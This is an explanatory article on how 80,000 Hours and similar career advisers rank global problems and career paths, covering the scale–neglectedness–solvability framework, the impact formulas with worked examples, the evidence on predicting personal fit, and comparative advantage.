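# How career advisers rank problems and career paths, and why many put AI risk first

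## What do these advisers do, and what terms do they use?

Impact-focused career advice is guidance on how to use a career to help other people as much as possible. A few organisations specialise in it, and the best known is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit based in London. Its name is the number of hours in a 40-year career at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year. The staff study which of the world's problems most need more people and which jobs contribute most to solving them. They publish the results and advise people one to one, both for free.

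The sum is rough. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *How to use your career to have a large impact* (2021), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the organisation, instead used 45 weeks a year for 45 years, which comes to 81,000 hours. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?* that if some thought could make a career of 80,000 hours just 1% better, it would be worth spending up to 800 hours on the thinking, or 20 weeks of full-time work. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI might shorten the average career, by automating most jobs or by causing a catastrophe, but says that someone with only 20,000 hours left still has to decide how to use them.

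### How 80,000 Hours began

80,000 Hours came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others the most. The movement was taking shape in Oxford when Todd, a second-year student of physics and philosophy there, went to a seminar by the ethicist Toby Ord on what it costs to save a life in different countries. The costs differed enormously. The British body that judges whether medicines are worth their price to the health service accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. The best of 108 health programmes that researchers had assessed in developing countries provided one for about £10 to £20.

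Todd concluded that if the best organisations in a field achieve 100 times as much as typical ones, then ten years at one of the best could achieve as much as 1,000 years at a typical one. The figures compare what money achieves when spent on different treatments, so they don't directly show how much a particular employee adds. But they gave him reason to think that the choice of job might matter far more than people assume, and he could find nobody who had looked into it.

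Ord introduced him to William MacAskill, then a doctoral student in philosophy, and the two began researching the question together. They presented their early ideas in a lecture in February 2011. By Todd's account, five of the about 30 people there changed their career plans completely, and several asked the pair to start an organisation. According to EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, the group was founded that July and was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so. According to 80,000 Hours' notes to an interview about its history, the later name came from a paper by MacAskill on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work anyway. The founders hired a full-time team in 2012, and the organisation now has more than 50 staff.

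### What it offers, and to whom

80,000 Hours' advice centres on its career guide, a free online course, also published as a book, that takes the reader from what makes a job satisfying to a written career plan. Its *How to have a fulfilling career that does good* summarises the plan in stages. A person first explores, then builds career capital (skills, connections, reputation, savings and anything else that puts them in a better position later), then uses it to work on an important problem.

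Besides the guide, 80,000 Hours publishes problem profiles, which each examine one problem and the case for working on it, and career reviews, which do the same for a path, meaning a type of career. Its site index lists more than thirty problem profiles, which extend well beyond AI to topics such as factory farming, nuclear weapons, land use reform and smoking in the developing world. The career reviews include nursing, actuarial science and diplomacy. 80,000 Hours also offers a podcast, a series of documentary-style videos, a job board, a headhunting service that introduces candidates to hiring managers, and one-to-one advice, which more than 7,500 people had received by early 2026.

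Although the library is broad, most of the staff's attention since early 2025 has gone to AI risk, the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI through loss of control, misuse or concentration of power. AI risk has topped the organisation's list of problems since 2016. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) still describes itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it would work on something else if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

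The advice is for a fairly narrow public. 80,000 Hours has in mind English-speaking students and professionals, mostly between 18 and 45, who have real options and enough security to make helping others a main goal. The one-to-one advice and the list of high-impact paths are for unusually ambitious and high-performing people, because the staff think that a small number of careers account for much of the good done. (The strategy also counts language models that serve these people as part of the audience.)

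### The difference from ordinary careers guidance

An ordinary careers adviser starts with what the client enjoys, what they are good at and who is hiring. Reviewing Todd's book in July 2026, the Hindustan Times traced the popular version of this approach to *What Colour is Your Parachute?* (1970) and said that career books since then have told readers to consider what they like and look for jobs to match. To show where this advice goes wrong, the reviewer cited a 2003 survey in which almost 90% of Canadian students said that they loved music, art or sport, fields that made up 3% of Canadian jobs.

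Todd complains instead that the advice he found as a student explained how to get various jobs but covered little about which were worth doing. He told Clearer Thinking that people choosing a problem to work on are usually advised not to try to compare problems, and to pick something they feel passionate about. He thinks this makes some sense, since people do better work, and stay at it longer, when it interests them. But he disputes the assumption that nobody can compare problems, which would leave motivation as the only basis for choosing.

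80,000 Hours therefore works in roughly the opposite order. It starts from the problems, looks for jobs that would help with them, and then asks which of those jobs would suit the person. This last step considers the client's interests as part of personal fit, which is how well someone would do in a path over time compared with the typical person in it. Todd says that people who follow the advice usually narrow their options to several paths that might do a lot of good, then choose between them mostly on fit. He doesn't expect anyone to ignore pay and enjoyment. He thinks a career has to serve several goals, and that existing advice leaves out the goal of doing good.

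This account of ordinary guidance comes from a competitor and from a reviewer of popular books, and a good university careers service may well do more than either suggests. Still, the difference in starting point seems real. A graduate can use a labour-market forecast to see where the vacancies will be, but not to judge whether an extra year of her work would do more good in malaria control or in pandemic prevention.

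### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

The advisers compare causes, which is their word for broad problems someone might work on. They call a cause pressing if one more person or dollar would do a lot of good there, and they judge how pressing it is by three criteria. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* introduces these in plain terms. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem, which depends on how many people it affects, how badly and for how long. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into it. Solvability, or tractability, is how much of the problem further effort would solve.

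Holden Karnofsky devised the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, according to the EA Forum. GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving, the foundation that provides most of 80,000 Hours' money. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the framework its exact form in late 2014, by defining each factor as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

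The terms on the right are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle quantities and leaves the good that one more person does. The multiplication is true by construction, so any error has to come from the numbers people put in.

Take two invented problems. Solving the first would save 10 million years of healthy life, and 100 people work on it. The second is ten times as big, at 100 million years, and 10,000 people work on it. Suppose that doubling the workforce would solve 10% of either. One more person on the first problem increases the effort by 1%, a hundredth of a doubling, which solves about 0.1% of the problem and saves 10,000 years of healthy life. One more person on the second increases the effort by 0.01%, solves about 0.001% and saves 1,000 years. The newcomer does ten times as much good on the smaller problem. (Strictly, the first few recruits in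 a doubling achieve more than the last few. Allowing for that raises both answers by a factor of about 1.4 and leaves the comparison almost unchanged.)

Neglectedness matters this much because returns diminish as people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s could have saved lives for roughly $300 each in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns in a broad field are probably logarithmic, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. If so, extra resources achieve about a tenth as much on a problem that already has ten times the resources. This may not hold in fields with fewer than about 100 people, where a newcomer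 can make everyone else more productive.

A problem's neglect is a reason to work on it only if people are neglecting it for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses ageing as a test case. Ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but very few institutes study how to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to do anything about. If they are right, low solvability cancels some or all of the advantage of working on a neglected problem. Solvability is usually the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, while scale and neglectedness concern things that exist now.

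The advisers score each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and add up the scores. By their figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. 80,000 Hours doesn't take the totals at face value, though they imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others. A very high score may be a mistake, and work that looks unimportant now may turn out to be useful later. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a difference of four points (a factor of 100) or more, and treats three or less as closer to a toss-up. The way a problem is defined can also affect its score. "Malaria" will score higher than "global health" because it is a promising part of the larger problem, and anyone with a favourite cause can raise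 its score by defining it narrowly.

### Existential risk and longtermism

Advisers' moral views affect how they judge a problem's scale. A key term here is "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future potential, such as a lasting loss of control over its own future. The chance of such a catastrophe in any one year may be small, but it adds up over time. For example, a hypothetical risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 8% over an 80-year lifetime.

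Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of future generations is among the most morally important things people can do. The main argument for it is that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. People who aren't longtermists can still worry about existential risk, since extinction would kill everyone now living, but the stakes are far larger if future generations count too.

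80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, and in practice it judges scale by what matters most for future generations. As a result, its published scoring table gives a 0.1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same score as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, and the example beside that score is curing cancer. 80,000 Hours says that such exchange rates are judgement calls, that it doesn't fully explain its reasoning for them, and that the yardsticks are somewhat out of date. A reader who disagrees can keep the method and substitute another measure of scale, which may produce a very different ranking.

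### A ranking for the next person

A list of the most pressing problems shows where one more person would do the most good, or the good they could do "at the margin". These are not necessarily the most important problems overall. For example, 80,000 Hours considers mass immunisation of children extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

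Of the two invented problems, the second is ten times as important in total, and anyone who could reassign all 10,100 workers would put about ten times as many on it as on the first. The first ranks higher only because the second now has a hundred times as many workers. If the first problem's workforce grew to about 1,000, a newcomer would do as much good on either. If the 10,000 people working on the second left because of the ranking, it would soon become the more pressing problem.

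The reviewer in the Hindustan Times objected that a focus on maximising good implies that only one choice is ever right. An emergency doctor should move to pandemic prevention, then to nuclear disarmament, and so on. That doesn't follow for a whole profession, because the ranking shifts as people move. The objection has more force for one doctor deciding this year, since the method does point her to a best option, though her own fit and the jobs open to her may change which one it is. 80,000 Hours says that it tries to avoid naive maximising, and it recommends that large groups spread over several problems, with each person looking for the place where they are strongest relative to the others. Its own readers, more than 10 million of them, are a large group, and if enough of them act on its ranking, they change the numbers the ranking is based on.

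## How are problem, path and personal fit combined?

A ranking of problems can't by itself tell anyone which job to take. Someone could pick the most pressing problem in the world and then spend ten years on an approach that doesn't work, or in a job she does badly. 80,000 Hours therefore brings in three more factors and multiplies all four together. The version in 80,000 Hours' *Starter guide* (2022) amounts to this:

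$$\text{impact} = \text{pressingness} \times \text{effectiveness of the solution} \times \text{leverage} \times \text{personal fit}$$

The best career, on this view, is the one with the highest product over its whole course.

### The four factors

Pressingness describes what an average newcomer would achieve on a problem. The other three factors adjust this estimate for a particular job and person.

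A solution's effectiveness is how much progress it makes compared with other approaches to the same problem. Someone who wants to reduce malaria could distribute bed nets or vaccines, or work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a mosquito population. In Clearer Thinking's *How to have a positive impact with your career* (2024), Benjamin Hilton, then a research analyst at 80,000 Hours, cited a comparison of health programmes in developing countries. The best was about 50 times as cost-effective as the median and, as he remembered it, about 30 times as cost-effective as the mean. The host, Spencer Greenberg, doubted that the ratio to the median means much, since many programmes may achieve nothing and anything useful is infinitely better than zero. Hilton answered that the comparison covers only programmes that people had tried, which already excluded the worst ideas.

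Leverage is the amount of money, attention or skill that a person can direct toward the solution. Greenberg gave the example of a surgeon who went to countries without cataract surgery and taught the local doctors while he operated, so they could continue after he left. An official who changes how a government spends its budget has another kind of leverage. Hilton thinks nearly everyone should aim for a high-leverage career, but he compared it to investing with borrowed money, which magnifies losses as well as gains. If the solution does harm, its value in the formula is negative, and more leverage or better fit makes the total more negative.

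The EA Forum's entry *Personal fit* formally defines personal fit as a person's productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the other candidates likely to take it. A fit of 1 is therefore average, and someone with a fit of 0.2 would get a fifth as much done as the average alternative candidate.

80,000 Hours illustrates the four factors with Sophie Rose, who was on course to become a doctor in Australia. She moved from clinical medicine to pandemic prevention, which was more neglected. When COVID-19 broke out, she took up an unusual solution: human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers so that they can test vaccines faster. She gained leverage by co-founding 1DaySooner, a nonprofit that signed up 30,000 volunteers for such trials, and the work suited her skills. (80,000 Hours chose a success story, of course, so her case explains the terms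 and is no evidence that the method usually works.)

Hilton said that people find the distinction between solution and leverage confusing, because a researcher, for instance, may think of her research as the solution and wonder where the leverage is. 80,000 Hours' later *Summary* of the same series merged the two into one factor, the size of a person's opportunity to contribute. 80,000 Hours stopped updating that series in 2023. By June 2026, its *Top career paths* had reduced the model to a path's potential and the person's ability to excel in it. The calculations below use three factors, with "path" standing for solution times leverage.

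### Why the factors multiply

80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* says that someone who is twice as good at a role has twice the impact in it. The other factors also scale each other, since a better solution does more good on a bigger problem, and extra leverage does more good behind a better solution. Multiplying the factors therefore gives a brilliant manager at a charity whose programme does nothing a score of zero, whereas adding them would misleadingly give her a respectable score for leverage and fit.

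Because the factors are multiplied, gains on each one compound. 80,000 Hours' *Why some of your career options probably have 100x the impact of others* gives the example of a problem where extra effort goes three times as far and a path where the person contributes three times as much, which together produce nine times the impact. An option ten times better on each of three factors would be 1,000 times better overall. In practice, 80,000 Hours makes the much smaller claim that people can often find a path ten times better than their current plan, and sometimes one more than 100 times better. Few options are better on every factor, and someone who switches to a more pressing problem may be less sure of their fit there.

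Multiplying the factors also means that a score near zero on any one of them ruins an option. Greenberg concluded that people should often work on whichever relevant skill they are worst at, because it may be holding back everything else. Hilton replied that people specialise, so someone who makes discoveries but explains them badly can leave the explaining to a colleague. Greenberg preferred to keep multiplying the factors and say that a person can outsource some of them. On either view, a near-zero score ruins an option only when nobody else can supply what the person lacks. Colleagues can do little, for example, if the solution itself doesn't work.

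The ranking depends mostly on whichever factor varies most among the options. Suppose the problems on someone's list differ by up to 100 times in pressingness, the paths by up to five times, and her fit by up to three. Her worst job on the top problem scores 100 × 1 × 1 = 100, and her best job on the bottom problem scores 1 × 5 × 3 = 15, so path and fit can't reverse the order of the problems. If the problems differ only by a factor of two, the same jobs score 2 and 15, and path and fit together outweigh the choice of problem.

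80,000 Hours says the choice of problem is probably the biggest driver of a person's impact. Hilton gave Greenberg a more careful answer, saying that it depends on which problems the person is choosing from. Choosing well from all the problems in the world makes a great difference, but moving between problems on a list of excellent ones makes little, and the same is true of solutions.

### The older framework

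80,000 Hours' original career framework was meant to answer a broader question, which was how good a job would be for someone overall, her own satisfaction included. According to the EA Forum's *Career framework*, it added three factors and multiplied the sum by the fourth:

$$(\text{role impact} + \text{career capital} + \text{supportive conditions}) \times \text{personal fit}$$

Role impact is the opportunity the job offers to do good now. It was the product of how pressing the problem is and how much the person can contribute through direct work, donations and advocacy. Supportive conditions are things that make a job bearable or better, such as engaging tasks, likeable colleagues, enough pay and a reasonable commute.

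It makes sense to add impact, career capital and job satisfaction because they are separate benefits. A master's degree may help nobody else for a year and still build plenty of career capital, and multiplying impact by career capital would wrongly give it a score of zero. Personal fit multiplies the whole sum because someone who excels at a job does more good, gains more career capital and tends to enjoy it more.

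The reader has to choose the weights in the sum, though. If one job scores 1 for role impact, 6 for career capital and 4 for supportive conditions, and another scores 7, 2 and 2, each adds up to 11. Doubling the weight on career capital puts the first job ahead by 17 to 13, while doubling the weight on role impact instead puts the second ahead by 18 to 12. 80,000 Hours sensibly advised people early in their careers to put more weight on career capital, and very altruistic people to put less on job satisfaction, but this advice doesn't specify by how much.

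The newer formula has no separate terms for career capital or satisfaction. Career capital still counts because the formula covers the whole career, and the skills someone builds at 25 raise her leverage and fit at 40. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to apply the formula to a single year of training. Satisfaction is now more of a condition on the choice, since 80,000 Hours says that a path that feels like a struggle is probably not sustainable, and so is probably not ideal even for impact. *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of the 80,000 Hours career guide, still adds career capital to immediate impact in what it calls an "MBA-style formula" for the perfect job.

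### The extension for people who work together

Both formulas treat a person as acting alone. For people who coordinate with others who share their aims, 80,000 Hours added relative fit and community capital. Relative fit is someone's ability in a job compared with that of other people in the community, and it determines her comparative advantage. Community capital is the community's capacity to do good in the future. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* has a rough formula for it:

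$$\text{community capital} = \text{sum of members' career capital} \times \text{coordination ability}$$

Coordination ability depends on things like honest dealing, shared information and the group's reputation. 80,000 Hours suggests that the multiplication could explain how small, well-coordinated groups, such as the campaign to ban landmines, sometimes compete with much larger ones. Recruiting also has a drawback, because a larger group is harder to coordinate. If a group of 100 equally able people grows to 120 and its coordination ability falls from 1.5 to 1.25, it gains nothing. A job can also be valuable without adding members, since making 1,000 people 1% more effective is worth as much as adding ten people.

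80,000 Hours lists relative fit and community capital as further considerations but leaves them out of the main formula. Adding relative fit would risk double-counting, since the same talent raises both a person's own fit and her relative fit.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a woman with a background in public administration has two job offers. Option A is technical research on a very pressing problem, where she would be a fifth as productive as the typical recruit. Option B is a government post on a problem a tenth as pressing, but it is a better path and she would be three times as productive as the typical recruit. This comparison leaves out, for now, who would take each job if she didn't.

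| | Pressingness | Path | Fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Option B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Option A, if its problem is 25 times as pressing as B's | 25 | 3 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Option A, if its problem is 100 times as pressing as B's | 100 | 3 | 0.2 | 60 |

B scores 15 and A scores 6, even though A's problem is ten times as pressing. Her fit is 15 times better in B and her path is about 1.7 times better, which combine to a factor of 25. A would therefore score higher only if its problem were more than 25 times as pressing as B's. If it were 100 times as pressing, a gap that 80,000 Hours is willing to believe exists between some problems, A would score 60 to B's 15, and the formula would rank a job she would do badly first.

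She has better ways to close the gap than revising her view of the problems. If training raised her fit for A from 0.2 to 0.5, the two options would be level at 15. A government post working on A's problem would be better still. With the same path and fit as in B, it would score 10 × 5 × 3 = 150, ten times as much as B. Similarly, Hilton argues that someone with no background in biology is probably a poor choice for technical work on pandemics, but may do well in policy or at founding an organisation.

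Her single figure for fit may also leave out a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose she thinks she has a one in four chance of being twice as productive as the typical researcher, and a three in four chance of being a fifth as productive. Her expected fit is then 0.65, which brings A's expected product to 19.5 and puts it ahead of B. The case for trying A would be even stronger if she could find out how well she fits within a year and still go back to B.

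80,000 Hours recommends giving ranges for risky options, with a realistic best and worst case for each factor. It says a small chance of a huge success can be worth taking for the sake of impact. It is much more cautious about the person's own life, and warns against anything that could end in burnout or bankruptcy.

### Errors in the product

All these numbers are guesses, and the product is less certain than any of them. Suppose the woman is 90% sure that each true value lies between a third of her estimate and three times it. If every guess were wrong in the same direction by the full amount, the product would be out by a factor of 27. Independent errors partly cancel, however. On a logarithmic scale they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for three factors the uncertainty is

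$$3^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.7$$

A's score of 6 could then stand for anything from about 0.9 to 40, and B's score of 15 for anything from about 2 to 100. If we take the estimates at face value, B has only about a 70% chance of being the better option. The break-even figure of 25 is no more certain. It depends on four of the guesses (path and fit for each job), so the true figure may be anywhere from about 3 to 225, a factor of nine either way.

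Comparisons between jobs on the same problem are somewhat more reliable, because a mistake about how pressing the problem is affects both scores equally and cancels out. The ratio of the two scores is uncertain by a factor of 9, compared with about 15 for jobs on different problems.

That is still fairly optimistic, because the errors may not be independent. Someone enthusiastic about a cause may overrate the problem, the proposed solution and her own talent for the work. Pressingness is also itself a product of three estimates, so its uncertainty is probably greater than a factor of three.

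A single fact can affect several of the scores. Neglectedness makes a problem more pressing, but it can also make a job harder to get, because a field with few workers usually has few employers and vacancies. If one problem is ten times as pressing as another purely because a tenth as many people work on it, and a job on it is ten times as hard to get, the advantage disappears (apart from whatever good the applicant does if she is turned down). An applicant can also give an option credit twice for the same thing, by counting the shortage of workers in pressingness and again as a reason why the path is promising.

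Solvability can also lead to double counting. Hilton told Clearer Thinking that one can estimate it as an average for a whole problem or for a specific person working on a specific solution. Anyone who uses the narrower estimate and then multiplies by solution and fit counts both twice. Fit also overlaps with leverage. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* explains that people who succeed at something gain reputation, credentials and connections, and may gain a platform or money, all of which are forms of leverage.

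Even if the errors are independent and unbiased, the option with the highest score is likely to be overestimated, because it probably reached the top partly through errors in its favour. If ten options are equally good and each score is uncertain by a factor of 6.7, the highest scorer will typically look nearly six times as good as it is.

The usual correction is to pull scores back toward the average. If the real differences between options are about as large as the errors, the best guess is half the apparent lead on a logarithmic scale, so an option that scores 100 times the average is probably only about ten times as good as the average. Less certain scores should be pulled back further, which can change the ranking as well as the gaps between options. 80,000 Hours mentions this effect, regression to the mean, as one reason to be sceptical of claims about very large differences. It matters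 most to someone comparing an exciting new option with her current job, because she knows that job well and is much less likely to have overestimated it.

### Using the formula without the numbers

The advisers themselves warn against taking the arithmetic literally. Hilton thinks that people who put numbers into the formula for pressingness often go wrong, because the quantities are so hard to estimate. His example is an argument for preventing extinction that multiplies up hundreds of trillions of future people and concludes that nothing else could matter as much. He objects that almost anything a person does now can be undone within 100 years, so the calculation needs a heavy discount for the chance of having no lasting effect. With the discount, he says, the result is much closer to the figures for other problems. (He does think that existential risk deserves priority. He objects to this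 way of showing it.)

Greenberg goes further. When effective altruists ask him how to calculate the good a project will do, he tells them they can't. In his experience, models with dozens of variables are brittle, and their results are realistically uncertain by two or three orders of magnitude. He finds them useful for learning which variables matter most, but he doesn't trust the output. Hilton mostly agreed, but he defended rough multiplication because we don't need an exact count of the world's animals to see that there are very many, and that this could make helping them important. He said he hadn't worked out how many lives his own career had saved, and didn't think the number would mean much.

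80,000 Hours usually suggests a simpler method, which is to make a shortlist and choose from it by personal fit. Todd repeated this advice in EconTalk's *Making your 80,000 hours count* (2026), and the organisation's list of career paths opens with it. For problems, an 80,000 Hours planning template lets readers either do their own research or start from the views of someone whose judgement they trust.

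The formula gives some support to this shortcut. When every option on the list is a strong path on a pressing problem, those two factors vary less, and fit is likely to account for more of the remaining difference. Fit is also the factor a person can learn most about for herself, by trying the work. She can't run a similar test of whether pandemics are more pressing than nuclear war. The shortcut still leaves uncertainty about problems. It treats everything on the list as roughly equal, and a reader who uses an adviser's list also adopts the adviser's errors.

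Holden Karnofsky, who devised the framework for comparing problems, puts more weight on fit from the start. He told Todd in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit* that he thinks most impact comes from extreme successes, and that good fit dramatically improves a person's chances of one. According to the EA Forum's *Career choice*, 80,000 Hours organises its advice around paths, while Karnofsky has mostly focused on aptitudes. But he also advises people to consider more than one framework.

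A shortlist can also be too short. In the worked example, B's problem is only a tenth as pressing as A's, so a list of only the top problems would leave B out, and the woman would never compare the two offers. 80,000 Hours accepts that the best opportunities in a path it ranks lower will often beat typical ones in a path it ranks higher. Someone with an unusually good offer that isn't on the list therefore has a reason to do the rough multiplication, and to check how much the numbers would have to change to alter the answer.

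## How much should personal fit and comparative advantage count?

Choosing from a shortlist by personal fit makes sense only if people differ a good deal in how well they would do a job and can tell beforehand which job they would do well. There is good evidence that people differ, but much weaker evidence that anyone can tell beforehand.

### How widely performance differs

80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of its 2026 guide, argues that fit matters even more than people think. It cites a study of leaders in various fields, in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom half made about 15%. The study put the most productive person's output at about 100 times that of the least productive. But someone choosing a career needs to know how the best performers compare with typical ones, and how much of that difference she could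 have predicted.

Todd looked into this in 2021 with Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. In what they call a shallow literature review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, they separate the results people achieved from the results anyone could have predicted.

For ordinary jobs they rely on a 1990 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch. Among applicants for simple jobs such as mail carrier, the standard deviation of output was 19% of the mean. It was 32% for jobs of medium complexity, such as cook, and 48% for complex ones, such as physician. Daniel and Todd say that the top 1% produce 3% to 3.7% of all output in the simple and medium jobs. That looks about twice too high, because by their own figures a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook,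 which would put the top 1%'s share just under 2%. (They do warn that they hadn't fully checked their spreadsheets.)

Results are much more unequal in some other fields. The top 1% of companies funded by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, account for more than 80% of the total value. Among scientists with long careers, someone at the 99th percentile publishes 3.8 times as many papers as the median scientist and receives 7.5 times as many citations. Part of this inequality comes from the market rather than from differences between people. Everyone can buy the best textbook, so a book slightly better than its rivals may take most of the sales, whereas even the best cook can feed only a limited number of people.

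Luck also plays a part. In a 2016 study of physicists, Sinatra and colleagues modelled the citations to each paper as the author's ability multiplied by luck. Luck accounted for most of the variation between single papers, but it largely averaged out over a career, and ability explained most of the difference in total citations. Even so, a scientist at the 99th percentile of ability gets only 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median scientist.

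Sinatra and colleagues could estimate a scientist's ability from her early papers, and the estimates predicted Nobel prizes better than her total citations did. But this is little help to a student, because the method counts citations ten years after publication, so an estimate based on someone's first six years of papers takes 16 years. A few fields have earlier signs. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is scored out of 42, each extra point goes with about 4.5% more citations, so ten extra points go with over 50% more.

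The review left Daniel and Todd slightly less confident that predicted performance is extremely unequal in many fields. Their best guess is still that large predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can scale, but they call this debatable. In his summary for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd says that people often fail to appreciate these differences and that others often oversell them.

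### How well anyone can predict it

Psychologists have spent about a century testing how well employers can pick good workers. They measure this by the correlation between a candidate's score and later job performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of the meta-analyses became the standard reference, with more than 6,500 citations. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined this work in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

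The dispute is about a statistical correction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will all be similar, and the test will seem to predict less among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. They had taken the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job, and then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom firms had almost never hired on the basis of that test, so most of them needed little or no adjustment. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side. Some of these are among them:

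| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Biographical data | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Match with interests | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The new figures are disputed. Oh, Le and Roth reply that the correction can matter for existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but think this requires conditions too unusual to be typical of the studies. A separate meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century found an even lower correlation for cognitive tests, at 0.23. Correlations also vary widely between settings. For structured interviews, the middle 80% range from 0.18 to 0.66.

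If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.42 means that the higher scorer of two random candidates will be the better worker about 64% of the time. The figure is 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% for a coin toss. 80,000 Hours concludes that even the best techniques are often wrong, and adds that these studies cover only the first couple of years in a job. The conclusion is fair for any single method, but employers can combine methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six methods together reach a correlation of 0.61, which would pick the better candidate about 71% of the time.

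We can roughly estimate how much fit a person could predict by combining these correlations with the spreads in output. In a complex job, the standard deviation of output is 48% of the mean. Structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with performance, so a candidate who scores one standard deviation above average should expect to be about 20% better than average. One who scores two standard deviations above, higher than about 98% of the others, should expect to be about 40% better, and nearly everyone's predicted fit will lie between 0.6 and 1.4. The worked example in the previous section used fits of 0.2 and 3. A fit of 0.2 is believable for someone without the training, since few such people apply. A fit of 3 would need strong evidence, or a field where results are very unequal.

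When 80,000 Hours argues that personal fit matters because people's output differs so much, it includes differences that nobody could have predicted when choosing a career. Those unpredictable differences are instead a reason to try a job and be ready to leave it.

### How to estimate fit

Structured interviews and biographical data did well in the table, so 80,000 Hours suggests asking people in the field, ideally those who have hired for such jobs, which traits lead to success and how one compares on them. Work samples did fairly well too, so it also suggests getting as close as possible to doing the actual work. Gut feeling most resembles an unstructured interview. 80,000 Hours thinks people develop good intuition when they get fast feedback and plenty of practice in a stable environment, as chess players do, and that career decisions offer none of these.

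A track record provides a first guess at personal fit. Suppose a graduate student is in the top quarter of her class, and half the students in her subject become academics. 80,000 Hours would put her in the top half of academics. That estimate is right if the stronger half of the class stays on, but too low if some of the best leave. She should compare herself with people who have had as much practice, and consider how fast she is improving as well as how good she is now. A record can mislead when it partly reflects a team's work. One study found that star investment analysts tended to fall in the industry rankings after another firm hired them away.

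Next come tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Spend two to five hours reading about the path.
2. Talk for a couple of hours to someone who works in it, and to a friend for an outside view.
3. Spend about 20 hours on three more conversations and a book or two.
4. Do a project of one to four weeks, such as volunteering or a round of job applications.
5. Only then commit to a placement or a degree lasting from two months to two years.

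The person revises her ranking after each step, and stops when it no longer changes or when she has used up the time she set aside. 80,000 Hours often meets people who want to try economics and apply straight away for a master's degree, when reading a textbook would have been a much easier test. It also recommends asking experts, but averaging the views of at least five because any one of them is unreliable. Even then, five experts who have all read the same CV may share the same mistake. Applying for many jobs also tests fit, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work.

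This seems sensible, though the studies tested employers judging applicants, and the methods may work less well for people judging themselves. Someone can also score highly for fit and still be unable to take the job. The Career Factors Framework, which Vaidehi posted on the EA Forum after surveying organisers of local effective altruism groups, adds money, health, visas, family obligations and access to good information. It grew out of the difficulties organisers outside the US and UK had in helping their members.

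### Comparative advantage

Personal fit is how well someone would do in one job compared with other people. Comparative advantage also takes into account how well each of them would do in other jobs, so it can give a different answer. Suppose a charity has one research post and one operations post, and Ann and Ben could each do either. The table shows how much good each person would do in each post.

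| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 |

If Ann takes operations and Ben takes research, the total is 8 + 6 = 14. If they swap, it is 10 + 2 = 12. Ann should therefore take operations, even though research is her strongest skill and she is better at it than Ben, because moving from research to operations lowers her contribution by 2 and would lower Ben's by 4.

This depends on there being only one research post. If there were two, both should do research, for a total of 16. It also depends on what Ben does. If he won't take either job, Ann should do research and contribute 10. If he will work in operations whatever she does, she should again do research, because the charity has no use for a second person in operations.

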